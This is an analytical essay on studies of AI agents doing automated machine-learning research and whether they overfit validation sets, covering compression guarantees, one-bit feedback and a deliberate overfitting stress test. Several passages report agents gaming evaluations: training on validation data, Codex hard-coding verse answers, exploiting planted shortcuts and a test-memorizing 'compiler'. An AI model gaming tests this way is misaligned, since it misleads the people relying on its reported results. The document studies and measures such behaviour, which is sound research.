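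This is a guess, and one piece of evidence counts against it. The 64-token WikiText prompt discussed above also omits the batch size, yet its reproducer passed. That prompt may have come from a different checkpoint, or the 5% tolerance may have hidden some loss of performance. Restoring the three items one at a time, with five reproducers for each version, would be an easy way to test this guess.

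Roth concludes from the drop that the reproducers do not succeed from prior knowledge alone, which seems right. If Claude would have chosen the whole recipe unprompted, removing three settings should have made no difference. But this result comes from one recipe for one task, and the main experiment on all eight tasks did not go below 32 tokens, so there is no reason to treat 16 tokens as a general threshold.

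### What a blank prompt achieves

Giving the reproducer no strategy measures its own contribution more directly. Bertran and colleagues did this on six of the tasks, with three reproducers each, and the resulting models performed about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint. On WikiText-103, they averaged 1.190 bits per byte on the holdout, compared with 1.182 for the explorer's first model. No run without a strategy came near the later checkpoints, so the researchers conclude that the later gains came from the information in the prompts. They did not run this baseline on the other two tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where all the failures occurred.

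The table below uses the blank-prompt results to check how demanding the 5% pass mark is for the three classification tasks that have the necessary figures. The first two columns of scores are holdout accuracies from the paper. The third is the final accuracy from the runs with one-bit feedback, because the paper gives no table of final accuracies for the runs that the compressor worked on. The last column is 95% of the third.

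| Dataset | Explorer's first checkpoint | Blank prompt | Final accuracy, one-bit runs | Pass mark at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 78.4% | 79.2% | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| SST-2 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 94.3% | 89.5% |
| Gene-Expr | 57.3% | 61.8% | 74.9% | 71.1% |

On Folktables and SST-2, the average blank-prompt model would pass as a reproduction of the explorer's *final* model, and so would the explorer's own first attempt. Passing on these two tasks is therefore very weak evidence that the prompt conveyed anything. On Gene-Expr, the blank-prompt result is more than nine points short of passing, so the passes at later checkpoints there are real evidence.

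This calculation mixes different runs and different portions of the data, so the exact margins are uncertain. The conclusion would change only if the explorer had done considerably better with numerical scores than with one-bit feedback, reaching more than 83.4% on Folktables or 95.9% on SST-2. That is unlikely, because the one-bit runs did at least as well as the numerical-score runs on every task's holdout. Chance variation is a bigger concern for Folktables, where the blank-prompt runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A run one standard deviation below the average would land right at the pass mark.

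The tasks scored by a loss have the same problem. The first checkpoint on HH-RLHF, the task about preferred replies, had a log-loss of 0.672. A model that always gives both replies even odds has a log-loss of ln 2, or 0.693, which is only 3% worse, so it would pass. At later checkpoints, a pass is informative only if the explorer was far enough ahead of the blank prompt. That would require a loss below about 0.647 on this task, 1.13 bits per byte on WikiText-103, and 92.2 on the image-generation task (where the blank prompt averaged 96.8). The paper shows those later scores only as curves.

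An agent given a blank prompt would probably have achieved about 12 of the 38 passes: all eight checkpoints on Folktables and SST-2, and the first checkpoint on each of the other four tasks with a baseline. Excluding those 12 leaves 26 passes out of 29, or 90%. This is close to the headline rate but is based on fewer passes, and 12 of the 26 come from the two image-classification tasks.

A blank prompt that nearly matches the explorer is consistent with the compression account, because it is the shortest possible description and contains nothing from the validation set. If it gets 79.2% on Folktables, then most of the explorer's accuracy didn't come from validation feedback and can't be a result of overfitting. Only the two or three points that the explorer gained by searching could come from overfitting, and a tolerance of 5% is too coarse to test them. An explorer at 81.9% could have gained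 its last four points purely by fitting the validation set, and a reproducer that lost all four would still pass. The close match between the explorer's validation and holdout scores is evidence against overfitting of that size, but the pass count adds no further evidence.

The pass mark is more lenient than it sounds at high accuracies. A CIFAR-10 model with 93.9% accuracy misclassifies 6.1% of the images, but a reproducer can pass with 89.2% accuracy, which means misclassifying 10.8%, nearly four-fifths more. The data would allow a much stricter test. With 50,000 validation examples, a Folktables score has a standard error of under 0.2 points, while the tolerance is about 4 points. Training runs also vary, so a stricter test would need several reproducers for each prompt, as in the WikiText sweep.

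It would also help to measure what share of the explorer's gain over a blank prompt each reproducer recovers. The pass mark at the final Gene-Expr checkpoint is already reasonable by that measure, since the reproducer has to recover about 9.3 of 13.1 points, or 71%. On Folktables and SST-2, it can pass without recovering any of the gain. The reproducers probably beat the pass mark by a wide margin, since Bertran and colleagues plot their scores level with the explorer's or slightly below at nearly every checkpoint. Those plots are better evidence for compressibility than the count of 38 out of 41.

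## Telling the agent only whether it improved

Output compression gives a guarantee only for the reproducer's model. Input compression restricts the search itself by giving the explorer only one bit for each model it submits, which lets Bertran and colleagues derive a guarantee for the explorer's own models. With 5,000 validation examples, this guarantee limits the gap to 4.7 points, while the guarantee for a model rebuilt from a 32-token prompt limits it to 19.6 points.

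### One bit per submission

The scoring software keeps a running best, the submitted model with the lowest validation loss so far. The loss to beat starts at infinity. Whenever the explorer submits a model, the software computes its validation loss. If this is lower than the running best's loss, the new model replaces it and the explorer gets a 1. Otherwise, including after a tie, the explorer gets a 0. The run ends after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first. Bertran and colleagues set T = 50 and K = 7 for every task.

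Here is an invented run of eight submissions on an image task. The explorer sees only the last column.

| Submission | Change | Validation accuracy | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starter code | 84.4% | 1 |
| 2 | Wider network | 87.1% | 1 |
| 3 | Higher learning rate | 86.8% | 0 |
| 4 | Mirrored training images | 90.2% | 1 |
| 5 | Different optimizer | 79.5% | 0 |
| 6 | More dropout | 90.1% | 0 |
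| 7 | Longer warm-up | 90.2% | 0 |
| 8 | Learning-rate schedule | 91.8% | 1 |

The replies form the string 11010001. The explorer can't tell from this string that the fifth model missed by more than ten points and the sixth by only a tenth of a point, or how much any of the successful changes gained. The first digit carries no information, because the first model always beats an empty record.

### Blum and Hardt's rounded scores

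The 2015 Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, also updates only when a submission beats the best so far, but it releases more information. When a submission beats the displayed score by more than a margin η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 2 points, the leaderboard for the run above would show 84, 88, 88, 90, and then 90 for every later submission. It would not show the last model's gain, because 91.8 is not more than 2 points above 90.

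The margin also limits how often the displayed score can change. Each change is at least η and scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η changes. Amazon's version has no margin, so a model that gets one more validation example right counts as an improvement. The comparison itself doesn't limit the number of ones, which is why the experimenters had to add the cap K.

Blum and Hardt guarantee that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best model submitted so far, with an error of at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the dependence on n to 1/n^0.4 with a randomized variant. Blum and Hardt also showed that no method can achieve an error of smaller order than √(log k/n), but left open whether any method can reach that limit. Neither of these two does. The guarantee is weak at the sizes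 that matter here. For 50 submissions and 5,000 examples, the formula in Blum and Hardt's proof gives an error of about 18 points even with the best choice of η. Amazon's version gets a much smaller bound by releasing no scores and stopping after seven improvements.

Withholding small gains had little effect on rankings in practice. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 submissions from a contest to predict the quality of photographs, held on the competition site Kaggle, and replayed them through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The resulting rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with only a few places swapped in the top ten. But the contestants had seen ordinary numerical scores, so the replay could not show whether they would have found equally good models under the Ladder. The Amazon experiment tests this with agents.

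### Counting the possible histories

The guarantee again requires a list of models that does not depend on the validation data. Here the list has one model for each possible string of replies, whereas for output compression it had one for each possible prompt.

Suppose we fix the training data and all the explorer's random choices, then feed it replies prepared in advance, regardless of how its models would really have scored. Given the replies 11010000, it always makes the same eight submissions, and the running best at the end is the fourth, the last to receive a 1. No validation data went into that model. In the invented run, the real replies up to the fourth submission were also 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the third checkpoint of the real run is exactly this model. Likewise, every checkpoint a real run could produce is the final running best for some prepared string.

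The first reply is always 1, so for the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 ones can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 places. This gives C(T−1, j−1) possible strings, the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1. In the run of eight, the third improvement could have arisen in C(7, 2) = 21 ways and the fourth in C(7, 3) = 35.

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then work as they did for prompts. Corollary 3 in the Amazon paper also divides the permitted risk δ among the K possible checkpoints, so that all their limits hold at once. With equal shares, the gap at the j-th improvement is at most

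√( ln(2K·C(T−1, j−1)/δ) / (2n) )

The table uses the paper's settings of T = 50, K = 7 and δ = 0.05.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Bits | Limit at n = 5,000 | Limit at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 2.4 points | 0.8 |
| 2nd | 49 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 17.7 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 20.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
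| 7th | 13,983,816 | 23.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The seventh improvement has about 14 million possible histories, the number of ways to choose six items from 49. Specifying one of them takes 24 bits, less than two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry, which is why these limits are so much lower than the ones for 32-token prompts. The first model has only one possible history. Its limit is 2.4 points, higher than the 1.9 for a single model chosen in advance, only because it gets a seventh of the permitted risk.

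A single count of all strings with one to seven ones would give every checkpoint the same limit of 4.72 points. Calculating a separate limit for each checkpoint gives lower limits for the early models and makes almost no difference to the last.

The experimenters must choose T and K in advance, as with the permitted prompt lengths. The guarantee also covers only one run at a time. If someone studied the results of a first run and planned a second on the same validation set, the second run's models would depend on those results as well as their own 50 replies, and the count would have to include both.

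The counting method dates from 2015. Dwork and colleagues used it for a procedure called SparseValidate, which checks an analyst's findings against a holdout and reveals something about the holdout only when a finding fails. They counted the reply strings with at most a given number of failures, where Bertran and colleagues count strings with a given number of improvements. Blum and Hardt's proof encodes the history of a leaderboard in much the same way, by recording when the display changed and to what. (They thank Roth for pointing out a similar argument in another context.)

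### Why the number of improvements needs a cap

New bests are rare when the submissions are just noise. Among independent random tries, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and the 500th one in 500. These chances add up to about 6.8 new bests in 500 tries, counting the first. Blum and Hardt saw this effect when they adapted their attack to the Ladder by combining only the guesses that had lowered the best score. There were too few such guesses to make the leaderboard's error larger than it would be from picking the luckiest of many random guesses.

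But the one-bit reply does not stop every attack. For example, an attacker could start with random guesses on a yes/no task with 5,000 validation examples. It uses a secret scrambling rule to sort all possible inputs into 500 groups, so about ten validation examples fall into each group, though the attacker doesn't know which ones. It then flips its answers on one group at a time, keeping the flip if the reply is 1 and undoing it if the reply is 0. For a group of ten, the better of the two versions gets 6.2 answers right on average. After about 500 submissions, the model scores about 62% on the validation set and still 50% on new data. This is slightly more overfitting than the majority vote achieved with full numerical scores.

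The attacker learns from every reply, because even a 0 shows which version of a group is better. Nearly four flips in ten succeed, so the attacker would reach its seventh improvement after about 17 submissions. A cap of seven improvements would end the run there, after a gain of only about 0.4 points.

The cap also lowers the formula's limit for attackers in general. With 500 submissions and no cap, there are 2^499 possible strings of replies, and the limit at 5,000 examples is 18.7 points. A cap of seven improvements lowers it to 6.0. The cap mattered less in the actual experiment because there were only 50 submissions. Without it, the limit would have been 6.1 points instead of 4.7.

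Such a cap does little harm to an honest search. None of the searches with numerical scores had more than eight checkpoints, so a cap of seven would have cut short few of them.

### How the agents did with one bit

Bertran and colleagues ran the explorer on each task three times with numerical scores and three times with one-bit replies. On all eight tasks, average holdout performance was as good or slightly better with the one-bit replies.

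The slight advantage is probably chance, since three runs per condition can't establish a small difference. The runs with numerical scores showed almost no overfitting, so hiding the scores could have prevented very little. More importantly, hiding them caused no visible loss of performance, though Bertran and colleagues more cautiously describe the loss as "little to no".

Part of the reason may be that the explorer's keep-or-revert rule needs only one bit per submission. Numerical scores can still help by showing which failed changes came close and might work in combination, but an agent that mostly keeps or reverts gains little from the exact score. Blum and Hardt similarly noted that human analysts who use held-out data only to check whether their latest submission is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. If the explorers behaved this way, they used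 less information than the scores contained, even in the runs with numerical scores. But the guarantee doesn't cover those runs, because the agent could have used the numbers.

Bertran and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation. They suggest that the useful part of the validation signal is coarse, since the agent often chooses between quite different strategies whose effects are large. A change that adds three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 will almost always get a 1. For a change worth a tenth of a point, the reply is nearly random, but the numerical score isn't much use then either.

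### Narrower intervals for accurate classifiers

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound however accurate the model is, even though an accurate model's scores vary less. If p is the model's accuracy, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but 0.24 at p = 0.94. Corollary 4 uses this lower variability to tighten the guarantee for tasks scored by accuracy.

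For an observed accuracy p̂ and a possible true accuracy q, define

KL(p̂‖q) = p̂·ln(p̂/q) + (1−p̂)·ln((1−p̂)/(1−q))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p̂ and grows as they move apart. If a model's true accuracy is q, the probability that its score on n examples lands at p̂ or further out on the same side is at most exp(−n·KL(p̂‖q)). The interval keeps every q for which this probability is not too small, meaning every q with

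n·KL(p̂‖q) ≤ ln(2K·C(T−1, j−1)/δ)

The right-hand side is the numerator from Corollary 3, so histories are counted as before, and only the treatment of each individual model is sharper.

The final CIFAR-10 model was the seventh improvement in its run and scored 93.94% on 5,000 validation images. The right-hand side is 22.1. Hoeffding's version gives an interval of 4.7 points on either side of the score. The new version gives an interval from 2.50 points below the score to 1.99 above, so the true accuracy lies between 91.4% and 95.9%. The interval extends further below the score because scores vary more at lower accuracies, so a true accuracy of 91.5% is harder to exclude than one equally far above the score.

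The next table covers the final models on the five classification tasks. Margins are in percentage points. Where the tighter interval is lopsided, the table shows its longer side.

| Dataset | Improvements | Validation accuracy | Hoeffding margin | Tighter margin | True accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-Expr | 7 | 74.86% | 2.35 | 2.07 | 72.8% |
| Folktables | 7 | 81.90% | 1.49 | 1.16 | 80.7% |
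| SST-2 | 4 | 94.26% | 1.97 | 0.96 | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 7 | 66.00% | 2.10 | 2.01 | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 93.94% | 4.70 | 2.50 | 91.4% |

The gain is largest on SST-2 and CIFAR-10, where accuracy is high, and smallest on ImageNet. On four of the five tasks, the run used all seven permitted improvements. Since the seventh ends a run, these explorers might have found better models if allowed to continue. The other three tasks have no such intervals, so the evidence for them is the comparison with numerical scores.

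Across all checkpoints on these five tasks, the tighter margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The observed validation–holdout gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points, and all were inside their intervals.

A gap of 1.9 points is compatible with the theorem, but it may still reflect some overfitting. Only CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Gene-Expr have intervals wide enough to contain it. For any of their final models, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of less than half a point, so 1.9 points is about four standard errors or more, which chance should almost never produce. Chance could explain the gap if it comes from an early CIFAR-10 model, because less accurate models have noisier scores. Otherwise, if the validation score was the higher of the two, one of these searches probably overfit by about a point. That would still be little overfitting, given that the explorer had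 up to 50 submissions.

### Which improvements the intervals certify

The limits hold for all checkpoints of a run together, so they can also show that a search made real progress. If a later model's interval lies entirely above an earlier model's, the later model is truly better, not just better suited to the validation set, with the usual 5% risk of error for the whole run.

Folktables is a useful example because the reproduction test was so uninformative there. With numerical scores, the explorer's first model was 78.4% accurate. If the one-bit run started at about the same accuracy, its first model's interval reached up to about 79.0%, while its final model's interval starts at 80.7%. At least 1.7 points of the roughly 3.5-point gain would then be real improvement.

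Small steps are much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, the final interval starts at 91.4%, and a fourth checkpoint would need a score of about 89% or less for its interval to end below that. Most late improvements on a task like this are too small to separate the intervals. When intervals overlap, the later model may still be better, but this method can't establish it. The method treats each model separately, although all of them were tested on the same validation examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Blum and Hardt's self-adjusting Ladder uses a paired test for this reason. The test uses the examples on which two models differ, so the difficulty they share cancels out. Blum and Hardt present it as a heuristic, because its usual assumptions fail when submissions depend on earlier replies. A paired comparison with a proper count of histories could probably certify smaller steps than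 the Amazon intervals do.

### Could the explorer have scored itself?

The experiment doesn't show that an agent can do good machine learning research with hardly any numerical feedback, because the explorer had another source of numbers. It had the whole labeled training set and could have set part of it aside as a private validation set.

The explorer could set aside some training data for private scoring and still have most of it left to train on. On CIFAR-10, setting aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images would give scores as precise as the real validation scores and leave 90% for training. On Folktables, setting aside 50,000 of the 150,000 examples would match the size of the official validation set. The explorer could then compare its ideas using exact private scores and submit only the promising ones, so the official reply would just confirm a choice it had already made with plenty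 of numerical feedback. Setting aside training data is standard practice in machine learning, so Claude would not need an unusual idea to do it.

Bertran and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They instruct the reproducer not to tune its settings, but they give the explorer no such rule. They tell the explorer in its prompt that only the validation metric counts, which sets its goal without restricting how it searches.

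The guarantee holds either way, because it treats the training data as fixed and the private scores come only from that data. An explorer that received the same replies in the same order would compute the same private scores and submit the same models, so private scoring doesn't lengthen the list of possible models. If the explorer overfitted its private validation set, the official score would still reveal it. Roth concludes from the two experiments that the channel from the validation set to the final strategy is "narrow in both directions", and self-scoring in the one-bit runs would not contradict that.

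If the explorers scored themselves, the claim that coarse feedback is enough is weaker, because the experiment then shows that an agent can replace detailed validation scores with detailed scores from training data. This works when both kinds of data come from the same source, as they do in the Amazon tasks. It would work less well if the training data were old or from a different population, or if there were too few labelled examples to set some aside for scoring. In those cases, an agent limited to one bit of feedback might fall well behind one given numerical scores.

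The explorers' saved scripts and notes could help answer part of the question, since code that splits the training set is easy to spot. It would be especially informative if such splits were more common in the one-bit runs than in the runs with numerical scores. A better test would be a run with no replies at all, in which the explorer could train and score itself as often as before but would have to choose its final model without any feedback from the validation set. The blank-prompt experiment wasn't such a test, because the reproducer was not allowed to search. The gap in performance between an explorer without replies and the others would show how much the validation bits, at most 24 of them by the seventh improvement, helped the search.

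## What happens when agents can see the validation data

If overfitted strategies could also be reproduced from a short prompt, successful reproduction would be little evidence against overfitting. The compression account predicts that when part of an explorer's score comes from fitting particular validation examples, a reproducer working from a short prompt and the training data should lose that part. The ordinary runs could not test this prediction because they produced almost no overfitting, so Bertran and colleagues made their agents overfit on purpose.

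### Getting the agents to overfit

In this stress test, the validation examples and their labels were in the explorer's workspace, where its code could load them. The researchers also changed the explorer's instructions to say that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE is to maximize validation accuracy", that past agents had done very well on this exact task, and that it should keep pushing. On five of the eight tasks, they also shrank the validation set, which makes it easier to memorize. In the training and validation sets, 10% of the labels for CIFAR-10 and 8% for Gene-Expr were wrong, which favours memorization because no general rule predicts wrong labels.

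| Task | Validation examples, main experiment | Stress test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 50,000 | 5,000 | Trained on training and validation data together |
| Gene-Expr | 20,000 | 1,000 | The same |
| SST-2 | 20,000 | 5,000 | Trained further on validation examples |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 200 | The same |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 500, from 100 classes | Added many copies of validation images to the training set |
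| CIFAR-100 Diffusion | 5,000 | 5,000 | Finished training on validation data alone |
| HH-RLHF | 5,000 | 5,000 | Trained further on validation examples |
| WikiText-103 | 5 million tokens | 5 million tokens | Finished training on validation data alone |

The agents exploited every task in the same basic way, by training on the validation data. Early in a run, the explorer's validation score, its holdout score and the reproducer's score usually stayed close together. Once the explorer began training on validation examples, its validation score kept improving while its holdout score stalled or got worse, and the reproducer's score followed the holdout score.

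### Thirty-eight overfitted checkpoints, all flagged

Bertran and colleagues counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than its holdout score. A classifier that scores 80% on the holdout would count as overfitted if it scored above 88% on the validation set. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 were overfitted by this definition. The compressor described each strategy in at most 128 tokens, and the test flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

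| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test detected all 38 overfitted checkpoints and raised six apparent false alarms among the other 64. Roth therefore offers compression as a way to detect overfitting as well as an explanation for its absence. He calls the 102 cases "experimental runs", but they are checkpoints, and those from the same run largely share a strategy. Once an explorer has started training on validation data, its next few checkpoints will probably all be overfitted in the same way, so the 38 detections are weaker evidence than 38 independent ones would be.

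The six false alarms may be ordinary failures to rebuild a model. They amount to 9% of the 64 checkpoints, and in the main experiment 7% of the checkpoints failed without any sign of overfitting. But some of the six may be correct detections that the 10% rule mislabelled. A model that does 7% better on the validation set than on the holdout has overfitted, but the rule doesn't count it. Very accurate classifiers can't reach the 10% threshold. A film-review classifier with 94% on the holdout could memorize every validation label and score 100%, which is only 6.4% better. If the reproducer scored 94%, the rule would count the correct flag as a false alarm. A breakdown of the six by task and size of gap would help to decide between these explanations.

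### Why the rebuilt models were bound to fall short

The perfect detection rate is less impressive given what a miss would have required. If an explorer scores 88% on the validation set and just under 80% on the holdout, the reproducer would need at least 83.8% on the validation set to avoid the flag. The reproducer never trains on the validation examples, so it would have to do about four points better on new data than the explorer's model did. That could happen if training on validation examples had badly damaged the explorer's model, but a reproducer whose model was only as good or slightly better would always trigger the flag.

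That argument does not depend on the prompt's length. If the reproducer had received the explorer's whole program, thousands of tokens long, but no validation data, the inflated part of the score would still have disappeared. The lines that load the validation examples would have found no file, and the reproducer is told to ignore them anyway. Almost any theory of why agents normally overfit so little would have predicted this drop in score, including theories that don't involve short descriptions.

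On CIFAR-10, the prompt was long enough to hold the memorized answers. A label from ten classes takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, so 200 labels take about 664 bits. At 16.6 bits per token, 128 tokens hold about 2,100 bits, more than three times as much.

A list of labels is not quite enough, because the rebuilt model also has to recognise which image it is looking at. But a sender with the validation images could solve that problem without sending any images:

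1. A fixed scrambling rule turns the pixels of any image into 200 numbers between 0 and 10.
2. The sender looks for 200 multipliers, also between 0 and 10. For each validation image, multiplying its numbers by the multipliers, adding up and taking the remainder after division by 11 must give the right label. This is a system of 200 equations with 200 unknowns, and about nine times in ten it has exactly one solution. If it doesn't, the sender tries another scrambling rule.
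3. The prompt contains the multipliers, which take about 692 bits, or 42 tokens if every token carries its full capacity.

A model built from this prompt would get all 200 validation images right but do no better than guessing on new ones. No sensible compressor would write such a prompt, so the example shows only that a lack of space can't explain the failure on this task.

The theorem doesn't explain it either. With 128 tokens and 200 examples, the formula for short prompts limits the gap to 193 points. Two accuracies can never differ by more than 100 points, so this limit rules out nothing. The limit is 122 points for the 500 ImageNet images and 86 points for the 1,000 Gene-Expr samples.

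Space matters more on the larger sets. The 5,000 yes/no labels for Folktables would not fit into 128 tokens, but overfitting by 10% does not require all of them. A model with 82% accuracy without overfitting would need to reach about 90% on the validation set. If its errors follow no pattern, the standard formula for lossy compression implies that this improvement requires about 1,100 bits, roughly half of what the prompt can hold.

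Bertran and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that information about particular validation examples cannot fit into a few tokens, and that even if it could, the reproducer would have no validation data to use it on. The second point is correct for what these agents did, since the reproducer cannot train on images it does not have. But this explanation is separate from description length, and it is enough by itself to account for all 38 failures. The researchers also say they did not set out to model "every subtle form of benchmark overuse". They wanted to know whether compression fails when validation-specific information is easy to exploit, and they found that it does.

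The stress test is more useful as a check on the rest of the study. It shows that these agents can overfit heavily when they can see the validation data, and that the holdout scores reveal it. The small gaps in the ordinary runs therefore didn't come from models too weak to memorize or from faulty measurement. The test also checks that the reproducers were isolated. If they had been able to access the validation files, they should have recovered some of the inflated scores.

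The compression method would catch validation examples that had slipped into the training data. Rerunning the explorer's training script without the validation file would catch the same mistake with less work, and so would testing on a fresh holdout. To justify using compression as a detector, researchers would need to show that it can catch something these simpler checks miss.

### What a harder test would look like

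A harder test would use overfitting that the reproducer could copy without seeing the validation set, so that only the length of the prompt could prevent it. The vote of 500 random rules, with its false advantage of ten points, would suit this test because a reproducer could regenerate the rules and would then need only the flips. With perfect packing, 16 tokens could carry about 266 flips, enough for a false advantage of about seven points, and 32 tokens could carry all 500 and restore the full ten. A language model would pack the bits much less efficiently and need longer prompts. If description length is what blocks overfitting, the inflated score should return gradually as the prompt grows, but the stress test used only one length.

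The existing tasks could serve the same purpose with a few changes. The experimenters could give the reproducer the validation inputs without their labels, drop the rule about ignoring validation data, and tell the compressor to preserve the validation score by any means. The 200 CIFAR-10 labels should then fit into 128 tokens, while reproducing all 5,000 SST-2 labels from scratch should take at least 300. If the CIFAR-10 labels failed to get through, the agents' habits would explain what the theory attributes to limited space. If all the SST-2 labels got through in 128 tokens, the reproducer would have to be getting information about them from somewhere else.

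Some forms of overfitting need so little space that compression could never catch them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Claude agents that had no access to labels and could only submit predictions for scoring. The agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. They also worked out the labels of the five test examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A seed is one number, and five yes/no labels take five bits, so both would fit easily into a short prompt. The theorem suggests they also do little harm on a large validation set. Picking the best of 100 equally good models with 94% accuracy inflates the score on 5,000 examples by about 0.8 points at most, well within the 5% tolerance.

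A short strategy can do far more damage if the validation set differs from the data that matter. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three artificial prediction tasks with planted shortcuts. In one, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training set and the public test set. An agent can look up an entity's average in the training data instead of learning a general rule. This greatly improves the public score, but the advantage disappears on a hidden set of new entities.

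"Predict each entity's training average" is a very short prompt and uses only training data, so a reproducer could follow it and match the inflated public score. The strategy would therefore pass the compression test. The theorem would still hold, because the hidden set comes from a different source. But such shortcuts are common in practice. Across the three tasks and seven agents, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut, and on the entity task they classified 82.5% that way.

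Another of the three tasks consists of pure noise, so an agent can improve its score only by fitting the public labels. The agents could read these labels, although the instructions allowed them to use the labels only for scoring. The judges found exploitation in only 16.3% of these runs. The smallest version has 20 public test rows, whose yes/no answers take 20 bits, little more than one token at full capacity. Larger versions have 2,000 and 20,000 rows. Running the compressor and reproducer on overfitted solutions at all three sizes would directly test whether space is what matters.

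### Answers that Codex wrote into its program

Agents sometimes memorize answers without being told to maximize a score at all costs. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found this while improving an application that checks how well people have memorized the Quran. The program receives a speech-recognition transcript of a recording and has to identify the verses, split the transcript between them, and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three tasks, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

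The researchers gave the same blank file and instructions to two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The agents wrote rules instead of training a model, so the 258 recordings served as both the training and validation set, and there was no holdout. After each miss, the failure report printed the verse numbers the program should have given.

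| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per run | 12–13 | 16–30 |
| Best score | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
| Lines of code | 202–341 | 387–486 |
| Verse numbers written into the code | 0, 0 and 0 | 39, 19 and 41 |

All six runs arrived at the same general method: standardize the spelling, use short word sequences to find the likely chapter, and then align the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex was only moderately ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Claude stopped at about that point and refused to write special cases for single recordings. Codex kept writing special cases for its remaining failures. One of its programs contains a rule that matches a single garbled transcript and returns the right verse. Another has a rule, written to fit one recording, that changes how it splits two verses when particular words are missing.

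The instructions did not forbid any of this. Askarbekuly and colleagues counted the answers with a script that looks for distinct six-digit strings in the final program, since every verse number has six digits. The script would also count a legitimate constant, such as the first verse of a chapter, and it would miss special cases that contain no verse number. The figures of 19 to 41 are therefore approximate, but the zeros for Claude reliably show that its final programs contained no verse numbers.

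These programs would make a better test of the compression account than the stress test did. The memorized answers are in the code, so a reproducer could use them without the recordings. The space these answers need can also be estimated. The Quran has 6,236 verses by the usual count, so identifying one takes about 12.6 bits, and identifying 41 takes about 520. Even with perfect packing, that would nearly fill a 32-token prompt, leaving little room to describe the transcripts that trigger each answer or the alignment method. If the account is right, a prompt of that length should keep most of the general method and lose most of the special cases, and Codex's score should rise back towards 0.03 or higher. The final programs are public, so other researchers could try this.

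### The same task with a holdout

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things at once. They set aside 107 recordings as a holdout and left 151 for the agents to work on. They removed the expected answers from the failure reports. They told both agents about the holdout and warned that memorized answers would not carry over to it. Finally, they ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project with no access to other runs. None of the new programs contained any verse numbers.

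The last column of the table leaves out the errors in rejecting recordings that are not recitation.

| Run | Visible recordings | Holdout, full score | Holdout, verses and splitting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

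Overfitting continued after the memorized answers were gone. In two of its runs, Codex brought its error on the visible recordings down to 0.008, but its error on the holdout was about ten times as high. Its code used general-looking rules tuned too closely to the visible recordings, so a search for stored answers would have missed the overfitting.

The extra tuning seems to have done no harm. On identifying and splitting verses, Codex averaged 0.085 on the holdout and Claude 0.121 (lower is better), which surprised the researchers because they had expected Codex's solution not to transfer. The difference is not firmly established, since Claude's best run did better than two of Codex's three runs. Codex's full score is worse on average only because one program accepted a recording that was not recitation. The holdout has only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5.

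The study can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorization. Without the expected answers in the failure reports, Codex had much less to copy. The holdout also made copying pointless, and the agents were warned of this. Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore credit the four changes together and suggest a follow-up that varies only the warning.

The contrast between Codex and Claude comes from three runs per agent on one task, so it may not extend beyond this setup, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Other results suggest that Claude is not immune. In the Amazon stress test, Claude trained on validation data on all eight tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited shortcuts at the highest rate, 76.1%, of the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write large programs against visible tests and then ran hidden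 ones. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower. Memorization may explain only part of that gap, because the hidden tests combine features that the visible ones check separately, so an incomplete program can fail them without having memorized anything. But Zhao and colleagues also found outright memorization, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table.

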